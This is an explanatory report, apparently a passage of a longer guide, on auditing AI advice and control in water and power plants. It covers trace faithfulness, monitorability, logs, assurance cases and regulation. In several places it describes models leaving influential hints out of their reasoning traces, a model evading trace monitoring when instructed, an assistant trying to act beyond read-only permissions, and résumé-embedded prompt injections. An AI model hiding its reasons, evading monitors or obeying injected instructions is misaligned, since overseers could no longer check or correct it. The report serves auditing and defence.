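In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts, for instance by arranging the example answers in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), the biases systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

Those models had no special training in producing long traces. Anthropic's 2025 study tested two that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, for some types of hint, these two acknowledged the hint's influence as little as 25% of the time. Another comparison found that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it tested only one type of hint.

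*Why Models Know But Don't Say* also reports a larger experiment on 12 reasoning models with public weights. A misleading hint swayed the answer in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of these, the model acknowledged the hint only in its trace, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither the trace nor the answer. An auditor who saw only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of the cases, and one who also saw the traces would have missed it in roughly one in eight.

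Emmons and colleagues had argued in 2025 that traces fail in this way when the model doesn't really need them, and become reliable when it does. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested that claim on hard problems, including the diagnosis of thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient. They looked at cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without a trace. They then removed one fact, sampled many new answers and calculated:

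smallest share of answers that depended on the fact = (rate with the fact − rate without it) ÷ rate with the fact

The auditor could do the same with the supervisor's remark. Suppose the assistant recommends leaving the pump off in 90 of 100 runs with the remark in the shift notes, and in 60 of 100 without it. At least 30 of the 90 recommendations depended on the remark. If only five of the 90 traces cite it as a reason, at least 25 omit a reason that the recommendation depended on.

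In the thyroid test, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A field labelled "query on thyroxine", a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either as a reason. When the researchers added each fact only after the trace had settled on an answer, sex had about 7% of its full effect and the thyroxine field about 14%. Most of the influence had therefore worked through the trace, even though its wording did not show it.

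The largest model in these experiments had 31 billion parameters, so bigger ones may behave differently. Bürger and colleagues also expect traces to become more reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the factor in question. The more important limit for an audit is that the calculation applies to a set of answers and, as they state, can't establish whether a fact influenced any individual response. A hundred runs could show that the supervisor's remark affects this kind of advice, but not that it affected the advice at 02:12.

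There is also evidence in favour of written reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether the reasons help an observer predict what a model will do in a similar case. For example, a model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then guesses the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation raises the share of correct guesses from 80% to 86%, it scores 30%, because it gained 6 of the 20 percentage points available.

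Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests a model has some information about its own behaviour that an outsider lacks.

But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models guessed wrong after reading them. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men.

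An auditor can also test the pump assistant's stated reason. If the advice depended on high pressure with low flow, it should change when the auditor replaces 9.2 bar with 6.2 bar and changes nothing else. If the assistant still recommends leaving the pump off in nearly every run, its stated reason was at best incomplete.

### Traces that are harder to read or to obtain

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported that the model had lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing, in this case from its trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better able to control what appears in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information there. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company also found Astra less likely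 than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, but still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond examining the trace.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes more practical difficulties that the UK's AI Security Institute had. Astra's traces were written in a compressed style and had more unclear phrases than before, although a reader could generally follow them. The institute also relied on summaries of the traces, and up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. If this happened in a control room, the record might have gaps where an agent had taken the most steps.

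A utility's auditor may not get the raw trace. Developers may withhold it because competitors could train their own models on it and because it may contain dangerous information that isn't in the answer. Davies and Bearman recommend giving access to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified third parties. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received raw traces under agreed terms in a pilot assessment, but a water regulator would have to negotiate its own terms.

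### What research on model internals can add

Interpretability researchers study the network's internal numbers, or activations, instead of its text. One tool they use is a probe, a small program trained to recognise a particular piece of information in the activations. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a 2026 study called "Reasoning Theater" used probes to find models whose answers were fixed early, though they continued to produce reasoning. A probe on the pump assistant might show that its answer, "leave the pump off", was fixed before the pressure appeared in its trace.

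Another 2026 study, *Trust, but Don't Verify*, combined an analysis of models' internals with tests of how they judge sources. The models responded to how methodical a source sounded, but hardly to whether its statistics were possible. The problem was present before the reasoning began, and the reasoning didn't correct it. In a plant, a well-written maintenance report with an impossible pressure reading might sway an assistant as much as a correct one. An auditor can test this by planting such a reading in a copy of a correct report.

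An auditor can use these findings to decide what to test, but not to explain one night's advice. A probe can detect information in the activations without showing that the model used it. It also needs examples with known answers to learn from and access to the activations, which a provider may refuse. Bürger and colleagues judge that identifying the key influences on a computation would require significant advances in interpretability, and add that nobody has defined precisely which influences count as "key". Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions from the same activations, with no agreed test to decide between them.

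### What an activity log can establish

The assistant's actions are much easier to check than its reasons. An activity log for that night might contain these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 02:12:05 | Operator asks whether to restart the pump |
| 02:12:07 | Assistant requests outlet pressure and flow, and receives 9.2 bar and 60 litres a second |
| 02:12:09 | Assistant retrieves version 3 of the pump manual and the shift notes |
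| 02:12:20 | Assistant recommends leaving the pump off and sending a crew |
| 02:12:21 | Assistant tries to lock the pump off, and the control system refuses because the assistant may only read data |
| 02:12:26 | Operator approves the crew |

The assistant never requested the readings from sensors further along the main. If it wrote in its reason that it had compared them, the log would prove that false. The log can't show how the assistant interpreted the readings it did receive. The software that carries out the requests has to write the log, because the model's own account of its actions would just be another written reason.

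The refusal at 02:12:21 is evidence about permissions. A utility could instead write the limits into the prompt and rely on the model to follow them. Roy and colleagues tested this on their hiring system by sending requests from a user without authority to change the rules. When the prompt did not state permissions, the models complied 65% of the time. Clear permission rules reduced this to 6%, and marking the user's text as separate from the system's instructions reduced it to about 1%.

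Instructions hidden in the applicants' résumés were harder to control, because one of the four models kept following them despite a warning and similar marking. A maintenance report could carry such instructions into a control room. Even 1% is a lot for commands to a pump. Roy and colleagues argue that the surrounding application must enforce permissions for consequential actions. The auditor can check this without understanding the model by sending a forbidden command from the assistant's account on a test system and confirming that the control system rejects it.

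The log should preserve the exact text of the retrieved documents as carefully as the sensor readings, so that the auditor can compare it with the stated reasons. In the hiring tests, all 93 attacks that reversed a decision also introduced a new problem into the justification, such as listing a missing qualification as present. Problems also appeared in 8 of the 2,098 cases in which the decision didn't change. A mismatch between the reasons and the sources can therefore be a sign of tampering, but a match would not prove how the model reached its decision.

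The auditor can use the saved documents and tool results to repeat the 02:12 request as often as needed without affecting the plant. If 40 of 100 runs recommend restarting the pump, the advice that night was partly due to chance, and the operator should have known that. If none do, the true rate could still be about 3%.

The approval entry shows who accepted the advice and that they took six seconds, which is enough time to read a recommendation but hardly enough to check it. The log also shows that the assistant never requested the tank level, so the operator approved the crew without learning from the assistant how long the district could go without the pump.

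## Combining tests, proofs and explanations in an assurance case

The 3% limit on how often the assistant would advise restarting the pump comes from a short calculation based on 100 runs without such advice. The same calculation works for any system whose mistakes can be counted, even an opaque one. But very rare mistakes can take thousands of years to count, so operators also need proofs, records and engineering judgement. They can combine these with test results in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

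### What failure-free tests can establish

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, whatever happened on earlier trials. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a long run without failures is unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

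Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The limit is therefore about 3 ÷ n. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

At one reading a minute, the pump network processes about 30,000 readings in three weeks. A false-stop rate of 1 in 10,000 would therefore mean about one needless stop a week. A single failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n. If the earlier estimate of five false stops a year was based on one false stop in 100,000 readings, the true figure could be as high as 25 a year.

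Safety-critical systems often have stricter targets. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers need about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, testers should expect to wait 114 years for one failure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

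Developers usually fix a program after each failure, and Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to try extrapolating from the resulting improvement instead of waiting. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Extrapolation has an even weaker basis when a provider retrains a network after each mistake, because retraining can change the network's behaviour everywhere and introduce new mistakes.

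Tests can also run faster than real time. Testing the pump network to the same target would take about 600 billion readings, which a network of its size could process in seven weeks. But the utility collects only 525,600 real readings a year. Software would have to generate almost all the rest, and someone would have to decide for each one whether the pump should have stopped. Butler and Finelli point out that checking the answers often makes testing slower than real operation.

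The pump doesn't need such an extreme target. If the utility can accept one needless stop in ten years, it needs 30 years of operation without one. That's still too long to wait, but the utility can replay old readings and simulate others.

### Independent trials and unchanged conditions

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Three weeks contain 30,000 minutes but only 21 days, and the reading at 02:11 is nearly a copy of the one at 02:10. If each day counts as one trial, n is 21, and the chance of a needless stop on any given day could be as high as 13%.

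Rare events cause a similar problem. Suppose the outlet gauge fails once in five years on average. A three-week test has about a 1% chance of including a failure, so a clean result would be almost no evidence of how the network handles a bad gauge. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the test would have to last 15 years. Replaying recorded readings with 3 bar added is far quicker, but it measures only how often the network stops the pump when the gauge is faulty. The utility then has to combine that figure with the gauge failure rate, which it can find only in maintenance records.

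The formula also assumes that p stays the same. Butler and Finelli note that a changing failure rate would require even more testing. Conditions in a plant change, and Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), guidance from Britain's energy regulator, lists ageing, environmental changes, changes in how equipment samples its signals, and shifts in how far staff trust the AI. A night operator who has seen ten correct alarms may check the eleventh less carefully, making the whole system less reliable even though the network is unchanged. If the provider retrains the network, the count of failure-free trials for the new version starts again at zero.

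Using redundancy to avoid long tests depends on the networks failing independently. If they do, two networks that each miss one dangerous blockage in 1,000 will both miss the same one only once in a million. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify assuming independence for separately written programs at very high levels of reliability. The assumption is just as doubtful for networks. Two networks trained on the same data, with no examples of faulty sensors, would probably both fail when a sensor is faulty. Testing the pair directly to confirm the one-in-a-million figure would take about 3 million trials.

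### Claims, arguments and counter-evidence

An assurance case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular place, such as "this network may control this pump without unacceptable risk to the district's water". The author divides the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Without it, an auditor has to guess what each test report is for.

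Suppose the utility claims that its run-time monitor, the simple program that can overrule the network, never lets the pump stop while a second gauge reads below 7 bar. The evidence is the monitor's list of rules. The argument is that one of these rules forbids such a stop and that every command to the motor passes through the monitor. An auditor inspecting the pump house might find a maintenance switch that connects the network directly to the motor. The rules would still be correct, but the argument would fail because commands could bypass the monitor.

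The author of an assurance case should look for counter-evidence and record it, together with the response to it. This is hard to do honestly, because the utility or the provider usually writes the case and wants it to succeed. If a case contains no counter-evidence, its author probably didn't look very hard. An auditor can ask for everything the author considered and rejected, including failed tests and unfinished proofs.

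### A short case for the pump

Suppose the utility wants to reconnect the network after the March stop. It has installed the second gauge and the monitor, and it has put the tank level on the night operator's screen. Its main worry is another needless stop that empties the tank, but the system also has to protect the main. The case might rest on five claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption left over | Who must vouch for it |
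|---|---|---|---|
| The approved network and monitor control the pump | Hashes, and a signed report from the controller | No command can reach the motor by another route | The utility's control engineer |
| The pump never stops while the second gauge reads below 7 bar | The monitor's rules, which the auditor reads and tries out | The second gauge is accurate | The technician who calibrates it |
| Needless stops at 7 bar or more are rare | None in 1,000 recorded episodes | Coming years will resemble the last five | The utility's operations engineer |
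| Staff restart the pump before the tank runs dry | 30 drills without a failure | Staff will do as well on a real night | The shift manager |
| Dangerous pressure still stops the pump | A proof that the network stops the pump whenever the outlet gauge reads above 9 bar | 9 bar is the right limit for this pipe | The provider for the proof, a pipe engineer for the limit |

The third claim counts episodes instead of minutes, so that the trials are closer to independent. Suppose the pressure reaches 7 bar about 200 times a year, mostly when the pump starts or a valve closes. The utility replays five years of these episodes, 1,000 in all, after setting aside the few in which the main was in danger. The network never stops the pump in the replay, so the upper limit is 3 needless stops in 1,000 episodes, or 0.6 a year. Even with this perfect test result, the limit is six times the utility's target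 of one needless stop in ten years.

The drills make up some of the difference. With 30 successes, the chance that staff fail to restart the pump in time is at most about 10%. Multiplying the two limits gives 0.06 a year, so a needless stop would empty the tank no more than about once in 17 years. Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so confidence in the combined figure is about 90%. The multiplication also assumes that needless stops are no more likely when staff are less able to respond. A storm that disturbs the pressure and keeps the crew busy elsewhere would break that assumption.

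Tests can't support the claim about dangerous pressure. If the main comes close to bursting once every two years, five years of records contain only two or three such events. A network that caught all three could still miss up to 63% of future ones. The proof covers every reading above 9 bar, including pressures the main has never reached.

Suppose an assessor then looks for counter-evidence. Attributions for past high scores show that the outlet gauge accounts for most of them, so the assessor adds 3 bar to that gauge's readings in all 1,000 episodes and replays them. The network stops the pump every time, because a true pressure of 7 bar now reads as 10. The monitor doesn't help, since the second gauge correctly reads 7 or more. None of the original episodes included a faulty gauge.

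The utility responds by adding another rule. If the gauges differ by more than 1 bar, the monitor keeps the pump running and alerts the operator, unless both read above 10 bar. The needless stops disappear from the replay, though an error of 0.9 bar could still cause one. But the new rule weakens the last claim in the table. If the outlet gauge reads 9.5 bar and the second gauge wrongly reads 8, the network signals a stop, but the monitor now blocks it. The proof about the network is still correct, but it no longer guarantees that the pump stops. The pipe engineer and the shift manager have to decide together how long the main can withstand 9.5 bar while someone checks the gauges.

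### Aviation rules that are still being written

Aviation regulators are trying to turn this kind of reasoning into rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) explained its approach in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September. It asks for evidence in proportion to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. A tool needs formal approval if a safety activity relies on its outputs unchecked, but may not need it if somebody fully and independently verifies them. By the same logic, the pump network would need much less evidence if it advised an engineer who checked the gauges than if it cut the motor itself.

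EASA sorts systems into four levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person who decides |
| 2 | Takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

The pump network was nominally at level 2 because the night operator could have overruled it. But EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. At 02:10, the operator had no second gauge and no tank level on the screen, and so had little ability to oversee the network.

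EASA wants explanations to have a level of detail "fit for the safety and operational context". Its paper doesn't prescribe attributions or any other method. An air traffic controller might need a warning that the system is operating outside the conditions it was designed for, while an investigator might need the inputs and the model's version. EASA also expects evidence that the training data represent real conditions, since a learned model's behaviour depends on them. That evidence would have been hard to produce for the March network, whose training data contained no examples of faulty sensors.

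None of this is settled law yet. EASA published guidance covering levels 1 and 2 in March 2024 and proposed a new edition on 3 June 2026. On 10 November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These specifications are generic, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt them to the rules for each branch of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA's September paper lists only the 2025 proposal.

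### Templates and controls for electricity

The US power industry has started on something similar. On 6 August 2026 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) announced a project to help utilities assess AI before they use it in operations, according to the American Public Power Association. EPRI's *SAFERai.power* proposes a risk file for each important use of AI. The file would record the system's purpose, the origin of its data, its limits, its test results, the arrangements for oversight and monitoring, and the events that should trigger a new assessment.

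EPRI wants separate evidence from the provider and from the utility, because a product can be suitable in principle and still be unsafe in a particular plant. In the pump case, the provider could have shown that its network met the contract, but only the utility could have known that one uncalibrated gauge fed the network and that the tank would be empty by 06:00. With separate files, an auditor also knows whom to question about each assumption.

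Utilities can't use most of this yet. EPRI plans templates for safety and reliability cases in months 13 to 18 of the project, and the full toolkit in 2028. The founding members include utilities, NERC, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to T&D World. NERC's involvement might make power company auditors more likely to accept the templates. But some members sell AI products that utilities may later assess with these tools. EPRI charges members $15,000 to $40,000 a year, depending on size, and says that larger fees don't buy more influence. That policy addresses the concern that large members could outvote small ones, but vendors may still be helping to write the tests for their own products.

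The Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E) lists 111 controls in 11 areas of risk. A control is a measure that an organisation takes against a risk and can show to an auditor. Rana's *AI governance and OT security for critical infrastructure* presents the framework as an addition to NERC's cybersecurity standards, meant to cover gaps such as tampering with models, undetected drift and the influence of AI outputs on operators. Rana finds that no mandatory standard governs these gaps. Rana's *Research led AI governance for critical infrastructure* gives seven stages for the controls, from governance and design to response and recovery.

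The framework is an April 2026 preprint by an independent researcher who also offers consulting on the subject, so a utility should treat it as one expert's proposal. A utility could also complete every item on any control list and still have no argument that the controls together make a particular pump safe. In an assurance case, each control would have to support a stated claim, and an auditor could ask what happens if that control fails. But a list helps an auditor notice a missing claim, which someone absorbed in writing the argument may overlook.

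Ofgem has not gone as far towards a fixed format. Its guidance sets out good practices that supplement existing duties, and names several frameworks that Ofgem keeps under review. One of them, AMLAS from the University of York, is a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components. A British power company wanting to write an assurance case now could start with AMLAS.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

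A utility may also ask an accounting firm to check its statements about AI. Accountants offer two levels of assurance under ISAE 3000, the international standard for most assurance work other than audits of accounts. For *reasonable* assurance, they gather enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and give a positive opinion, for example that the statement is correct in all material respects. For *limited* assurance, they do less work, accept more risk, and report only that nothing came to their attention suggesting the statement is materially wrong.

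Suppose the utility publishes its figure of at most 0.6 needless stops a year. For limited assurance, an accountant might interview the engineers, read the test report and check the arithmetic. For reasonable assurance, the accountant would probably bring in a specialist to choose episodes from the historian, rerun the network on them, and find out how the utility decided which episodes to set aside. Someone who reads "nothing came to our attention" should therefore ask how thoroughly the accountant checked the figure.

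Neither level of assurance corresponds to the 95% in a statistical test, and even reasonable assurance isn't a guarantee. The 95% reflects how surprising the test results would be if the failure rate were higher, but the accountant also has to consider whether someone left out awkward episodes.

Both levels of assurance require suitable criteria for judging a statement. "Our AI is safe" comes with no such criteria, and assessors still lack technical standards for AI in plants. An assurance case can replace that statement with narrower claims about, for example, which network was running or how often it stopped the pump in the replay. An accountant could give reasonable assurance on the network's identity and still have no opinion on whether 9 bar is the right limit. If the utility's annual report says only that its AI "received assurance", readers may not realise that the assurance covered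 one claim and not the other.

### Whether an operator needs reasons at all

Many engineers would say that if the network tests well and the utility limits the damage it can do, the utility need not worry about why the network produced 1.4. They could point to aspirin, which doctors prescribed for about 70 years before researchers discovered, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They could also point to the relief valves that plant engineers fit, which open at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise.

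Official guidance partly supports them. Ofgem holds that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", and expects the surrounding system to contribute much of the overall reliability. Its claim is too broad, since a two-neuron network can be explained completely. The pump case also supports them, because the monitor would have kept the water on without an explanation. So do the experiments in which explanations did not, on average, improve people's decisions.

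The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks. A drug trial can compare thousands of patients who took the drug with thousands who didn't, and the drug stays the same afterwards. The utility has one main, two or three near-bursts on record, and a neural network that may change with the next update. Testing can replace reasons only where failures are frequent enough to count and people notice them. Needless stops meet both conditions fairly well, but missed bursts don't, so the pump case relies on a proof for them.

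People who insist on explanations worry that a model can reach correct answers on the wrong grounds. For example, one program sorted online posts with 94% accuracy by relying on their message headers. Suppose every near-burst in the pump network's training data happened during a frost, and the network learned to associate a cold pump house with danger. It would do well on test readings from the same winters but might miss a blockage in July. A large attribution for temperature would suggest this problem, and the engineers could confirm it by changing only the temperature in old readings and running the network again.

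With only a dozen sensors, the utility could run that test on each one without any attribution. Explanations help more when there are too many inputs to try, and Yadav and colleagues' experiments with decision trees suggest that honestly computed explanations can make most of the test runs unnecessary. The evidence favours using explanations to find where a model decides on the wrong grounds, provided the people who compute them want to find faults. It favours direct tests for confirming what an explanation suggests, and when the explanation comes from someone with an interest in hiding the fault.

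The other argument for giving reasons is about responsibility. From October 2028, a NERC standard will require power companies to monitor their internal networks for attacks, and an article in Utility Dive warns that using AI tools to do this will cause trouble in audits. The article argues that "the model determined it" is not documentation when an auditor asks why a tool flagged one event and ignored another, though this is a prediction about how auditors will react. A company could answer with the logged scores of both events, the threshold, and test results for similar events, if it had kept them. Ofgem similarly asks organisations to keep records that explain the basis of AI decisions, in as much detail as the risk justifies.

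An auditor can often assign responsibility without knowing why a model produced its output. Ofgem states that an organisation can't outsource accountability for safety, so a British power company would be accountable for a needless shutdown even if nobody could explain it.

The reasons behind an alarm do matter for judging the night operator. The screen showed an alarm and no reason to doubt it, so accepting it was understandable. If the screen had shown that the whole rise in the score came from one gauge, leaving the pump off for almost four hours would have been much harder to defend. A utility that adds explanations to its screens makes its night staff more answerable for the alarms they accept, so it has to give them a second gauge to check and the authority to restart the pump.
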